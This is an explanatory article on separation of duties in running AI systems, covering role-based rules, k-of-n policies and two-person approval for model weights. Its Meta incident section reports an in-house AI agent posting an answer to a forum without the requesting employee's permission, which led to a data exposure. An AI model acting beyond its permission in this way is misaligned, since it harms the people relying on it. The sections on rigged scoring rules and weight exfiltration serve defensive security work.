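# Separation of duties in operating AI systems: who may deploy, configure, train, attach tools and read the logs

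## What separation of duties means, and why it matters for AI systems

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive operation among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. Accountants, banks and armed forces relied on it long before computers existed.

An engineer at a company with a popular chatbot opens the file that holds the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before a user's message. She adds a sentence telling the model how to answer questions about an election, saves the file and presses "publish". Within minutes the chatbot is following the new sentence in conversations with millions of people. Nobody retrained the model, and no user installed an update. If she needed no colleague for any of those steps, then the company's control over what its product tells the public rested, for that afternoon, on her alone. (xAI blamed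 an unauthorized change of this kind for remarks by its chatbot Grok in May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported.)

In an operation like this, a requester proposes the change, an approver permits it, an executor carries it out, and a reviewer checks it afterwards. One person can hold more than one of these roles. A small team may well let the requester carry out the change, as long as the system blocks it until someone else has approved it.

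### Related rules, and where they come apart

Least privilege means giving each person only the permissions their job needs. Separation of duties limits what a single job may include, so a company can satisfy least privilege without dividing any duties. Suppose an account can access only the file that contains the system prompt. It cannot read users' conversations, start a training run or log in to a server, but it can write, approve and publish changes to the prompt. If the account's owner is responsible for every step of updating the prompt, her job needs all three permissions, and the account satisfies least privilege. It fails separation of duties because she can change the prompt without anyone else's approval.

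Conversely, an administrator can have far too many permissions even though her duties are properly separated. She might have rights over forty machines and use only three, but need a colleague's consent to alter any of the forty.

Software companies already know a version of this rule for ordinary code. P-SSCRM is a framework for managing risk in software supply chains. Its *G.3.2 Separation of duties* suggests denying contracted developers the privilege of moving code they wrote into production, the live system that customers use.

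Two-person approval is a technical rule that lets an action run only after a second authorized person agrees. It is probably the most direct way to enforce separation of duties on a computer, but duties can remain undivided even with the rule in place. One person may control both accounts, or the requester may be able to switch the rule off. Shared accounts cause a similar problem because the computer cannot identify which person is using the account.

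Need-to-know is narrower because it governs only who may see information. The prompt engineer with her single file can also satisfy it while still being able to publish alone.

An independent audit takes place after the event. If someone from another department reviews every prompt change the next morning, users will already have spent a night with whatever the engineer wrote, even when the audit works as intended. That delay may be tolerable for a bad prompt, because the company can restore the old text. It is not tolerable when someone steals a copy of the model, because an auditor can establish that the copying took place but cannot get the copy back.

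### From bookkeeping to NIST

The oldest form of separation of duties is divided bookkeeping, in which one person records payments and another handles the cash, so a theft by either leaves a mismatch that the other can find. Two-key rules divide physical control in the same way.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper, Saltzer and Schroeder described the computing version as "separation of privilege" and credited R. Needham with pointing out its relevance in 1973. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, organizations or programs. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. They offered the principle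 as a warning sign for designers rather than an absolute rule.

The plainest modern statement of separation of duties is in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formally titled *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST wrote it chiefly for federal agencies, but private companies also adopt it, by choice or because a contract requires it. Its control AC-5 requires an organization to identify and document the duties that one person must not hold together, and then to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties", which means setting the system's permissions to match that list.

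AC-5 leaves each organization to list the duties it must separate. An organization can draw on long experience to do this for a payroll system, but for an AI system it has to work out for itself which duties are dangerous in combination. NIST's accompanying discussion does specify one pairing to avoid, which is that security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. It also notes that violations can span several systems, so an organization has to review permissions across all of them together. For example, an engineer may have only editing rights in the system that stores prompts and only publishing rights in the system that serves the chatbot. Each permission looks harmless separately, but together they could let the engineer change a prompt and publish it without anyone else's involvement.

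Elsewhere, the catalogue allows an organization to provide an emergency override of its access controls when human life or a critical mission is at stake. The organization must define the conditions for the override beforehand and record each use.

Guidance written for AI has so far covered least privilege more than separation of duties. NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of controls to particular kinds of system, and the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists a planned overlay for AI developers. (The project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence".) In a discussion draft on predictive AI, NIST (2026) spelled out least privilege for users, services, models and pipelines, but left AC-5, the control for separation of duties, off its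 list of candidate controls. The omission may mean little, because NIST called the list incomplete and assumed that an organization already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system, which include AC-5 according to the listing in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. However, those standard controls also include least privilege, and NIST still wrote AI-specific guidance for it.

Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of measures for AI risks, similarly tells companies to minimize internal access to models and weights. It also applies least privilege to AI agents (models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions), but none of its controls mentions separation of duties by name.

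### The parts of an AI system

To decide which duties to separate, we need some idea of which parts of an AI system people can access or change. The central part is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Several other parts of the system are much easier to change than the weights.

When a user sends a message, a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model that blocks prohibited inputs and outputs, may check it first. The main model then receives the message along with the system prompt. If the request requires it, the model can use a tool, an outside function such as a browser, a database or a code runner, and use the result in its answer. The classifier or a similar one checks the answer before the user receives it.

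The system writes logs, some of which record conversations between users and the model. An audit log records who did what and when, and the company keeps it so that others can check. It should cover the staff's actions as well as the model's.

Training happens earlier and elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A task and its scoring rule make up a training environment. The person who writes the scoring rule in effect defines what counts as good behaviour.

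Most of this appears on the list of AI assets in *General controls*, published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The list includes training data, model parameters (also called weights) and the system prompts that software inserts into a model's input. OWASP also notes that AI engineers often have to work with sensitive data to train and test the model, whereas conventional software engineers normally avoid it. Restricting access therefore protects less on its own than it would in an ordinary software team.

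### Five operations and a team of eight

Imagine a company that runs a public chatbot on a model it trains itself. Its AI team has eight people.

| Job | Everyday work |
|---|---|
| Product lead | Sets priorities and answers to management for the chatbot |
| Release engineer | Moves finished model versions onto the servers that users reach |
| Prompt engineer | Writes and edits the system prompt |
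| Safeguards engineer | Maintains the safeguard classifiers and sets how strict they are |
| Training engineer | Builds training environments and starts training runs |
| Tools engineer | Connects the model to browsers, databases and other services |
| Access administrator | Creates accounts, grants permissions and removes them |
| Log auditor | Keeps the audit logs and reads them |

Between them they carry out five sensitive operations: they deploy models, configure them, train them, attach tools to them and inspect the logs.

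Deploying a model means putting a version of it into service. A release engineer who can deploy alone could release a version that failed its safety tests or was never tested. The work may also give the engineer access to the weights, since they have to be copied onto the servers, and no one could take back a private copy made during that process.

Configuring means changing the settings that shape the chatbot's behaviour, but not its weights. The prompt engineer could add the sentence about the election. The safeguards engineer could loosen a classifier until it blocked nothing, or exempt a friend's account from it. These changes take effect quickly and are the easiest to reverse, provided someone has kept the earlier version. For this reason, OWASP recommends tracking versions of code, configuration, training data and models together.

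Training is slower than configuration and harder to inspect. The training engineer could change a scoring rule to reward the model for behaviour nobody else had asked for, such as recommending one firm's products. That behaviour would then be in the model's weights, which colleagues cannot read the way they read a prompt, and restoring an earlier configuration file would not remove it.

Attaching tools to a model changes the kind of harm it can do. A chatbot that can only write may mislead its users, but one that can send email or alter customer records can also cause harm directly. The tools engineer, working alone, could connect the model to the whole customer database when the new feature needs only one table. Google's approach is to keep both the number of tools and the permitted actions to a minimum, but someone other than the person who wants the feature finished should help decide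 what that minimum is.

A log auditor could invade users' privacy by reading their conversations out of curiosity. An auditor who can also delete log entries could hide what a colleague did in any of the other operations, because the reviewer relies on the logs.

The access administrator performs none of the five duties but may be the most powerful person on the team. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder describes "hierarchical control", in which another authorization controls each record of who may do what, so the permissions form a tree with someone at the top. An administrator who can grant himself the right to write, approve and publish effectively has that right already, which is a good reason for the rule that keeps him away from the audit logs.

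### Malice and mistakes

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who could cause harm through their authorized access, deliberately or by mistake. Separation of duties addresses both kinds of harm, but in different ways and not equally well.

NIST's discussion of AC-5 is about malice, specifically abuse of privileges and "malevolent activity without collusion". The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, written for the state's own agencies, explains the reasoning that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone.

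To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the eight independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to sabotage the chatbot in a given year. If any of them can do it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 per cent. If sabotage takes two, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.27 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. Nearly all of this reduction depends on the assumption of independence, which fails if a manager can pressure a subordinate or the whole team shares a grievance.

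The calculation also assumes that the second person looks. A saboteur facing an approver who clicks "yes" without reading needs no accomplice at all.

The same division of duties can stop an outsider who has stolen one employee's password, because the thief can do only what that employee could do alone. NIST's text on least privilege describes misuse of powerful functions by compromised accounts and by authorized users acting "either intentionally or unintentionally".

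An incident at Meta in March 2026 is an example of the unintentional kind. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague put the question to an in-house AI agent. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, the agent posted a wrong answer to the forum without the colleague's permission. An employee acted on it, and for about two hours engineers could reach company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson said the exposure would not have happened if the engineer had known better "or did other checks". Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* also carried the spokesperson's remarks.

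Those checks might have meant review by a second person or just a second look by the employee, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether the change needed anyone's approval. Still, an approver has a fair chance of catching this sort of error. The employee had no reason to hide the change, and a colleague might have stopped it by asking why so many engineers were about to gain access. If one change in a hundred contains a serious error and the approver notices seven in ten of these errors, three changes in a thousand go wrong instead of ten.

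Sabotage is harder to catch than a mistake, because a saboteur chooses how to word the request, when to submit it and, if the system allows it, who approves it. To catch either one, the approver has to understand the change and pay attention. Guarding against sabotage also requires an approver whom the requester cannot choose or pressure, which is hard to arrange in a team of eight.

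## How a separation rule is written and tested

Accountants' way of dividing duties entered computer security largely through a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security at the time mainly aimed to keep secrets. Clark and Wilson looked at how businesses control fraud and error, where the main worry is falsified records. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

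One example Clark and Wilson used, which Li, Tripunitara and Bizri later took up in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, was a company buying goods. The purchase has four steps: ordering the goods, matching the supplier's invoice to the order, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorizing payment. An employee who controls all four can pay a friend's firm for a delivery that never happened. The records will all agree, and the computer has no way to check whether the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson proposed giving the steps to different people, so that more than one person would have to lie to produce a consistent set of false records.

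They also required that staff change protected data only through programs someone has certified as sound, and that whoever certifies a program may not run it. At the chatbot company, the protected data would include the live system prompt, and one of the programs would be the script that copies a new prompt onto the servers. An engineer allowed to both certify and run that script could add a line that skips the approval check, certify the script, and run it the same afternoon.

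In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon and Zurko (1997) pointed out a gap in the rule. Clark and Wilson's formal model did not record who had certified what, so a security administrator had to remember the restriction and enforce it by hand.

Clark and Wilson also suggested randomly choosing the people who perform an operation, so that two conspirators could work together only by chance.

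### Roles and histories

Companies commonly group permissions into named roles and then assign people to those roles. Suppose the chatbot company has an Author role for editing the system prompt and an Approver role for approving the edits. The strictest rule is that nobody may ever belong to both roles, which Simon and Zurko call static separation of duty.

A static rule is easy to check, because an administrator only has to compare two membership lists. Rules that depend on people's behaviour are harder to check. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) explains that a company can establish compliance with them only while the system is running, and that the system has to identify the user as well as her role.

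Simon and Zurko considered static separation too rigid for real organizations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. On a team of eight, it would bar a product lead who approves prompt changes from ever writing one, even if a colleague was available to approve it.

Static rules can also fail when people change jobs. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses the right to place orders and then gains the right to authorize payments. He never has both permissions at once, yet he can now authorize payment for his own order. The prompt engineer could similarly approve her own change if she submitted it on Friday and became product lead on Monday. To prevent this, the company would have to clear her pending changes before the move or keep a record of who wrote them.

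Simple dynamic separation lets a person belong to both roles but not use them at the same time. This does very little to separate duties, because the prompt engineer can log in as an Author, write her change, log out, then log in as an Approver and approve it. Li and colleagues conclude that rules of this type serve least privilege instead, since they limit only how much power someone has in a single session.

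Under object-based separation, the prompt engineer may use both roles, but she may not act on any item she has already acted on. She can therefore approve a colleague's change but not her own. If the rule is read literally, it also stops her from fixing a typo in her own draft.

Operational separation lets one person hold several roles, as long as those roles together do not cover every step of a task. If a change must be edited, approved and released, one person could be both Author and Approver, provided that somebody else had to release it.

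Simon and Zurko added history-based separation, which combines the object-based and operational kinds. The system records who did what to which item, and it blocks a step only if that step would let one person complete the whole task on the same item. They picture this record as a three-dimensional grid of people, actions and items, with a mark for each combination that has occurred.

They worked through the idea with purchase orders. Anyone on a list of creators may create an order, and anyone on a list of approvers may approve it if someone else created it. Creation has to come first, because otherwise an approver could get around the rule by approving a bogus order that no authorized creator had made. In a stricter version, two different approvers must approve the order, in either sequence, before anyone on either list, including its creator, can ship it. For the chatbot, this version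 would let the prompt engineer publish her own change once two colleagues had approved it.

For a team of eight, a history-based rule is probably the best choice, because colleagues can cover for each other and the rule only stops them from approving their own work. It works only if the system can identify both the item and the person. The system has to treat every version of a prompt as a new item. Otherwise, the engineer can get the product lead's approval for a harmless sentence and then publish a different one. To identify the person, Simon and Zurko group all of someone's accounts under a single "actor", so that the rule applies to the person rather than to each account. They concede that the software cannot guarantee that it has found every account, and that an administrator has to check this by other means.

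In 1990, Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that had a sensible separation policy but broke Clark and Wilson's rules. According to Simon and Zurko, a manager chose officers of the day from two groups with no members in common, and each transaction needed one officer from each group. The documentation suggested that in a small company the manager could also serve as an officer, an exception that a team of eight would be tempted to make too.

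### The k-of-n policy

All of these rules are about particular roles or steps, but Li and colleagues express the underlying aim in terms of permissions and numbers of people. For a sensitive task that requires n permissions, they choose a number k, greater than 1 and no greater than n, and require that no group of fewer than k people hold all n permissions between them.

In symbols, let P(u) be the set of permissions that person u holds. For every choice of k − 1 people,

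P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}.

In other words, if any k − 1 people pool their permissions, at least one of the n is still missing.

If the eight-person team sets k = 2 for three permissions (editing a prompt, approving the change and releasing it), nobody may hold all three. The prompt engineer could edit and release, as long as someone else had to approve. She could also edit and approve, and the release engineer would then publish any change marked as approved. Few companies would want that. They can prevent it by adding a second policy, also with k = 2, that covers only editing and approving. Li and colleagues do the same in the purchasing example, where the four steps require at least three people and a separate policy stops anyone from both ordering goods and authorizing payment.

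With k = 3, nobody may hold more than one of the three permissions. If the prompt engineer could both edit and release, she and the product lead could publish a change between them, and the policy requires three people. (This assumes that somebody holds each permission. If nobody can approve, nothing can go out and the policy is satisfied trivially.)

Eight people are just enough to separate editing, approval and release with some cover for holidays. The prompt and safeguards engineers could edit, the product lead and the training engineer could approve, and the release and tools engineers could release. The access administrator and the log auditor would hold none of these permissions. On paper, publishing a change would then take at least three people.

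However, the policy would accept the training engineer's approval of a change to the safeguard classifiers even if she knows very little about how they work. Li and Wang (2006), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, note that separation policies specify how many people a task needs but not what qualifications those people should have.

### Checking people, or limiting roles

For k = 2, the policy is easy to check, because an administrator only has to see whether any one person holds every permission on the list. For k = 3, she has to check every pair of people, and a team of eight has 28 pairs. The work grows quickly with the size of the organization. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users, which would have about 800 million pairs to check, and more than ten trillion groups of three.

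Checking that no group of k − 1 people holds all the permissions is, in general, coNP-complete. If the policy fails, a single counterexample shows it, because a computer can quickly confirm that a named group holds them all. But no known method quickly finds such a group, or rules one out, in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof shows that the problem contains a well-known puzzle called set covering, in which the task is to decide whether B sets from an overlapping collection can together include every element. Here each person is a set of permissions, and B is k − 1.

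The running time of a straightforward check grows exponentially only with k, the number of people required for each sensitive task. A company that requires two people can therefore check its policy directly, even if it has thousands of staff.

Role-based systems normally enforce separation indirectly, by limiting role membership. The usual limit makes two roles mutually exclusive, so nobody can belong to both. More generally, a rule can bar anyone from belonging to t or more roles out of a list of m. A computer can check this by counting how many of the listed roles each person has, and when someone joins a new role, it only has to check that person.

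A limit on roles is only a means of enforcing the policy, and it may fail. Suppose the company makes Author and Approver mutually exclusive, then creates an On-call role for the night shift that can approve and release urgent fixes. An Author who joins the night shift can edit, approve and release without breaking the limit. Li and colleagues warn that confusing the limit with the policy makes gaps like this easy to miss. The American standard for role-based systems encourages the confusion by calling the limits themselves "static separation of duty".

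To rule out such gaps, a company would have to prove that its role limits guarantee the policy no matter who joins which role. Li and colleagues show that this problem is also coNP-complete, even in what looks like the simplest case, where every limit is a pair of exclusive roles and k is 2. The problem is hard because some permissions belong to several roles, which gives a person many ways to assemble the full set.

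Role limits still have practical advantages. A company needs to repeat the difficult proof only when it changes what a role can do or which roles include others. People change roles much more often, and those changes need only the quick check. The difficulty of the proof also depends on the number of roles rather than the number of people, and the bank with 40,000 users had about 1,300 roles. Li and colleagues also translate the proof into a standard logic problem called satisfiability, and existing programs can solve most instances of it efficiently.

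Another option is to derive the role limits from the policy. If each permission has its own role and every role has at least one member, the translation is exact when k = 2 (nobody may be in all n roles) and when k = n (nobody may be in two). These two cases cover the team's three permissions. No exact translation exists for values in between. Suppose the company adds a fourth permission, to test a change, and requires three people for the four steps. Li and colleagues' method offers four limits, each of which makes three of the roles mutually exclusive and leaves the fourth unrestricted. If testing is the unrestricted role, the limit guarantees that a change takes three people, but it also forbids harmless arrangements, such as one person editing and releasing while a colleague tests and another approves.

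A team of eight doesn't need any of this, because it can check the policy on paper whenever someone's permissions change. It will have more trouble finding out what permissions each person has.

### The hidden path

Li and colleagues' proofs assume that having one permission never gives someone another, but in practice it often does. Suppose the team gives each permission to one person, and the release engineer also maintains the release pipeline, the software that checks for an approval and copies the new prompt onto the servers.

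| Person | Permissions on the list | Permissions in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | Edit | Edit |
| Product lead | Approve | Approve |
| Release engineer | Release | Edit, approve, release |
| Access administrator | None | Edit, approve, release |

According to the list, this arrangement satisfies the policy for k = 3. In fact, it fails even for k = 2.

Forbidding the access administrator to grant himself permissions would not help much, because he also creates accounts. He could invent three employees, give each of them one permission and log in as each in turn. This would satisfy even a history-based rule, because its records would show three people.

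The release engineer can edit the pipeline so that it skips the approval check or fetches a different file. Clark and Wilson's rule that nobody may certify a program and then run it addresses this problem. But a company will apply the rule to its pipeline only if it recognizes that the pipeline needs certifying, which is easy to overlook when everyone is worrying about the prompt.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Toward Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, developed a method to show a company exactly whom it is trusting when administrators can change people's roles. The analysis starts from people's current roles, the administrators who can grant or remove those roles, and a set of people the company has decided to trust. It then checks whether any sequence of grants and removals by everyone else could lead to a situation that should never occur.

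Their example is a bank where nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier, and where moving someone between the two jobs must involve at least two administrators. For a cashier called Carl to become a loan officer, one administrator has to remove him from his old role, another assign him to the basic employee role, and a third make him a loan officer. *ARBAC Policy for a Large Multi-National Bank* (2011) sets out similar rules for a bank with 18 branches and proposes testing them with queries of the same kind.

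In general, this problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is even harder than coNP-complete. The search has to cover the present situation and every other one that administrators could create. Some restricted versions are much easier, including one that fits how Oracle's software administers roles.

The chatbot company could answer its query without software. The query asks whether any one person could gain permission to edit, approve and release, assuming the company trusts nobody. The access administrator could, in a few steps. Requiring a second administrator to agree to every grant and every new account would close that path, as long as neither administrator could switch the requirement off alone.

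However, Jha and colleagues' analysis would miss the release engineer. It covers changes to people's roles and assumes that only trusted staff change what a role can do. It does not model a person rewriting the program that enforces the rule. To find that path, the company has to check who can edit each of its programs and what each program has permission to do.

Programs can have far more permissions than they need. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 applications from open-source repositories that run on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs in the cloud. On average, the applications had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. Slightly more than half had no excess permissions, so some applications with very many raise the average, particularly those where a developer had used a wildcard, a symbol that can grant every action a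 service offers. About 19 per cent had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker gain more.

The study did not consider malicious insiders, and public code may be laxer than a company's own. Even so, an engineer who can change and deploy a program can generally use its permissions, so a company checking a k-of-n policy should count those permissions as the engineer's.

Permissions can also grow without anyone at the company changing them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta mention that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added the right to read stored files to a ready-made policy meant to give access only to metadata. After a change like that, a company would have to check its separation rules again, but it might not know it needed to.

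### What a second person is worth

Suppose the company has closed these paths, so that a change actually requires two people. Some invented numbers give a rough idea of how much safer this makes the company.

If 20 people have access and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to abuse it, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The chance that at least two are willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹), or about 1.7 per cent. The chance that at least three are willing is about 0.1 per cent.

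Requiring a second person therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about 11. For the team of eight, the same assumptions gave a reduction from 7.7 to 0.27 per cent, a factor of nearly 30. The reduction is larger because eight people can form only 28 pairs, whereas 20 people can form 190. Removing people who don't need access makes any system safer, but it helps more when the system requires two people.

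Those figures depend on attentive approvers. If approvers let 20 per cent of requests through without looking and catch the abuse the rest of the time, a saboteur acting alone has a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Over five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

Together, the two calculations give a chance of about 12 per cent that at least one of the 20 people is willing and that one such person succeeds within five attempts. That is much closer to the 18 per cent for a company with no approval rule than to the 1.7 per cent for one with perfect approvers.

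Adding a second approver helps. If both must agree and each independently fails to look 20 per cent of the time, a single attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, and five attempts have about an 18 per cent chance. But if the second approver tends to sign because the first already has, the five-attempt chance moves back towards 67 per cent, which is the chance with only one approver.

The number of attempts also matters. If someone looks into the first refusal and the saboteur loses her access, she gets only one try, and her chance of success with a single approver falls from 67 per cent to 20 per cent. This doesn't require more attentive approvers, but the company would have to record refused requests and make somebody responsible for following them up.

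## Two-person approval for access to model weights

A company has good reason to apply its strictest two-person rule to model weights, because it cannot undo their theft and few employees need to copy them. RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, for a study of how to protect weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words, approximately. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, and can do so without the owner's classifiers and monitoring.

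Weights are also easier to protect than most of a company's secrets. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and shows up in network traffic, while an engineer can simply remember a model's design. In a later report on the techniques behind AI progress, RAND described that knowledge as spread across code, documents, conversations and people. No approval rule can cover all of those, but a rule can cover a file, especially one that most staff never have to open. People who work with a model usually just need to send it inputs and receive outputs, which they can do through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

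### Anthropic's procedure, step by step

The best-documented version of the rule comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" of every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical production systems. Employees would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even young AI companies had the resources to do this, and said it was still implementing the rule itself. In October 2024, it added that it planned to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights, which would leave fewer requests to approve.

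*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's working system for two-person approval. AI Safety Level 3 is a set of safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under these safeguards, as a precaution. Any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

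Suppose the eight-person chatbot company adopts this procedure, and the release engineer needs to copy a new model onto the servers.

Her security key is a small device that uses a stored secret to answer a fresh challenge at each login. The secret never leaves the device, so someone who tricks her into revealing her password still cannot log in as her. But the key offers little protection if an attacker has planted malware on her laptop and waits until she has logged in, and none if she is the thief.

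Writing a justification takes an honest engineer a minute, but it makes a dishonest one commit to a story that somebody can check, for example against the release calendar. Accepting a reason as vague as "debugging" weakens the check, because she hardly has to lie to give it.

The second person's authorization divides the duty. It has to come at the time of the request, so the engineer can't get a colleague's consent in advance and use it months later. An attacker who controls her account would also need that colleague's authorization. Anthropic claims only that this step makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. It doesn't describe the approver beyond "a second party", so a company copying the procedure would have to decide whether the engineer may choose her own approver, and whether the approver must know enough about her work to recognize a strange request.

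Automatic expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen account to reach the weights. If an engineer needs the weights for four hours a week, standing access would expose them to anyone who steals the account for all 168 hours. Temporary access exposes them for about 2 per cent of the week, unless the thief can also get a request approved. Expiry also removes permissions that people would otherwise keep after changing jobs.

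However, a copy made during those four hours does not expire. Anthropic's answer to this is a separate control, a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. With invented numbers, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, each approval lasts eight hours, and the network lets out no more than 10 megabytes per second. In one session the engineer could send out

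10 MB/s × 28,800 s = 288 GB,

or about 14 per cent of the model. She would need seven sessions to take all of it, and therefore seven approvals, with a week or more in which someone might notice the traffic. A thief could reduce the number by storing each weight less precisely. If that shrank the model to a quarter of its size, two sessions would be enough. In 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary, and expected them to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time".

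The two controls also make monitoring easier. When few people have access, and only for short periods, security staff have fewer legitimate sessions to sort through and can more easily notice an unusual one.

Most of what outsiders know about this system comes from Anthropic. The company reported that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, but did not say whether any affected two-party control. A single bypass could matter more than all four steps, because a thief would use it to avoid the approval process. For the same reason, Anthropic requires extra review of some changes to the code around the weights.

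### Rotation, emergencies and a European rule

NIST's catalogue contains a general version of this rule, AC-3(2), which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full. The rule requires an organization to enforce "dual authorization", NIST's term for two-person approval, for certain privileged commands or other actions. As with AC-5, NIST leaves each organization to choose which ones. For weights, a sensible list would cover reading, copying and moving them, and changing who may approve these actions.

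NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty of approval, to make collusion harder. The benefit depends on how the approver is chosen. If the system picks one of the release engineer's seven colleagues at random, an accomplice among them has a one in seven chance of receiving her request. But if she can withdraw the request and try again, the chance that he receives at least one of five requests is 1 − (6/7)⁵, or about 54 per cent. The system should therefore keep the same approver for a resubmitted request, or at least report the withdrawals to someone. A published rota would be worse, since she could wait until the accomplice was on duty.

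Rotation also brings in approvers who know less about the work. In a team of eight, the person on duty might be the prompt engineer, who may not know whether a release requires a full copy of the weights.

NIST has changed its advice on emergencies. In what appears to be an older version of the control, kept by the security company Tenable, organizations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. NIST now asks them to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases. This seems the better advice for weights, because most urgent actions don't involve copying them. If a model is causing harm, a company can let one person shut it down or cut off a user. It can still require two people to approve copying the weights, since a ten-minute delay there rarely hurts anybody.

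The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for a different danger, mistaken identity. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows an exception in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the obligation to 2 December 2027.

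The European article does not cover model weights, but it requires more of the two people than NIST's AC-3(2) does. Under AC-3(2), an approver only has to approve, whereas the European article requires each person to examine the evidence separately and be capable of judging it.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

How strict a company's two-person rule needs to be depends on who might want the weights. A RAND study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attackers each should withstand. It also identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

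The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that SL1 is enough to stop amateurs, SL3 is for more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and SL5 is for a company that has become a state's priority target. Leading AI companies do not publish their levels, but the speaker estimated that most were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

One step RAND recommended companies take right away was to reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights. This requires no new technology, and it helps most where stealing the weights requires two people.

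Thiergart and colleagues attempt to spell out SL5 in a draft standard. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 as a preliminary draft and expect to revise it considerably. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft's acknowledgments do not imply that they endorse it. No company has to follow the standard, but it shows what specialists think defending against such an attacker would require.

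The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorize operations on the weights, at least one of them a custodian. Custodians have the highest of five sensitivity levels, SenL-5. To reach it, they would have to disclose their background in detail and go through verified interviews, then accept intensive monitoring at work and some restrictions after leaving.

The second person should probably be a custodian, who has been vetted and whose job includes looking after weights. But a small group of custodians gives a foreign intelligence service a short list of people to recruit or threaten. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough against such an opponent and suggest that governments may have to help.

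They propose two ways of enforcing dual authorization. One is an approval workflow like Anthropic's, in which software checks that both people have agreed. The other is split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a cryptographic key. Suppose the key is the single digit 7. The company picks a random digit, say 4, and gives it to one custodian. The other custodian gets 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. (If the sum exceeds 9, only its last digit counts.) The custodian with the 4 learns nothing about the key, because the other digit could be anything from 0 to 9, which leaves every key equally likely. Real keys are far longer but can be split in the same way.

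An administrator who can edit an approval workflow can remove the approval check. Split knowledge avoids this weakness because no edit can reveal half of a key that isn't on the computer. However, the machine that joins the two halves then has the whole key, and anyone who controls that machine could copy it.

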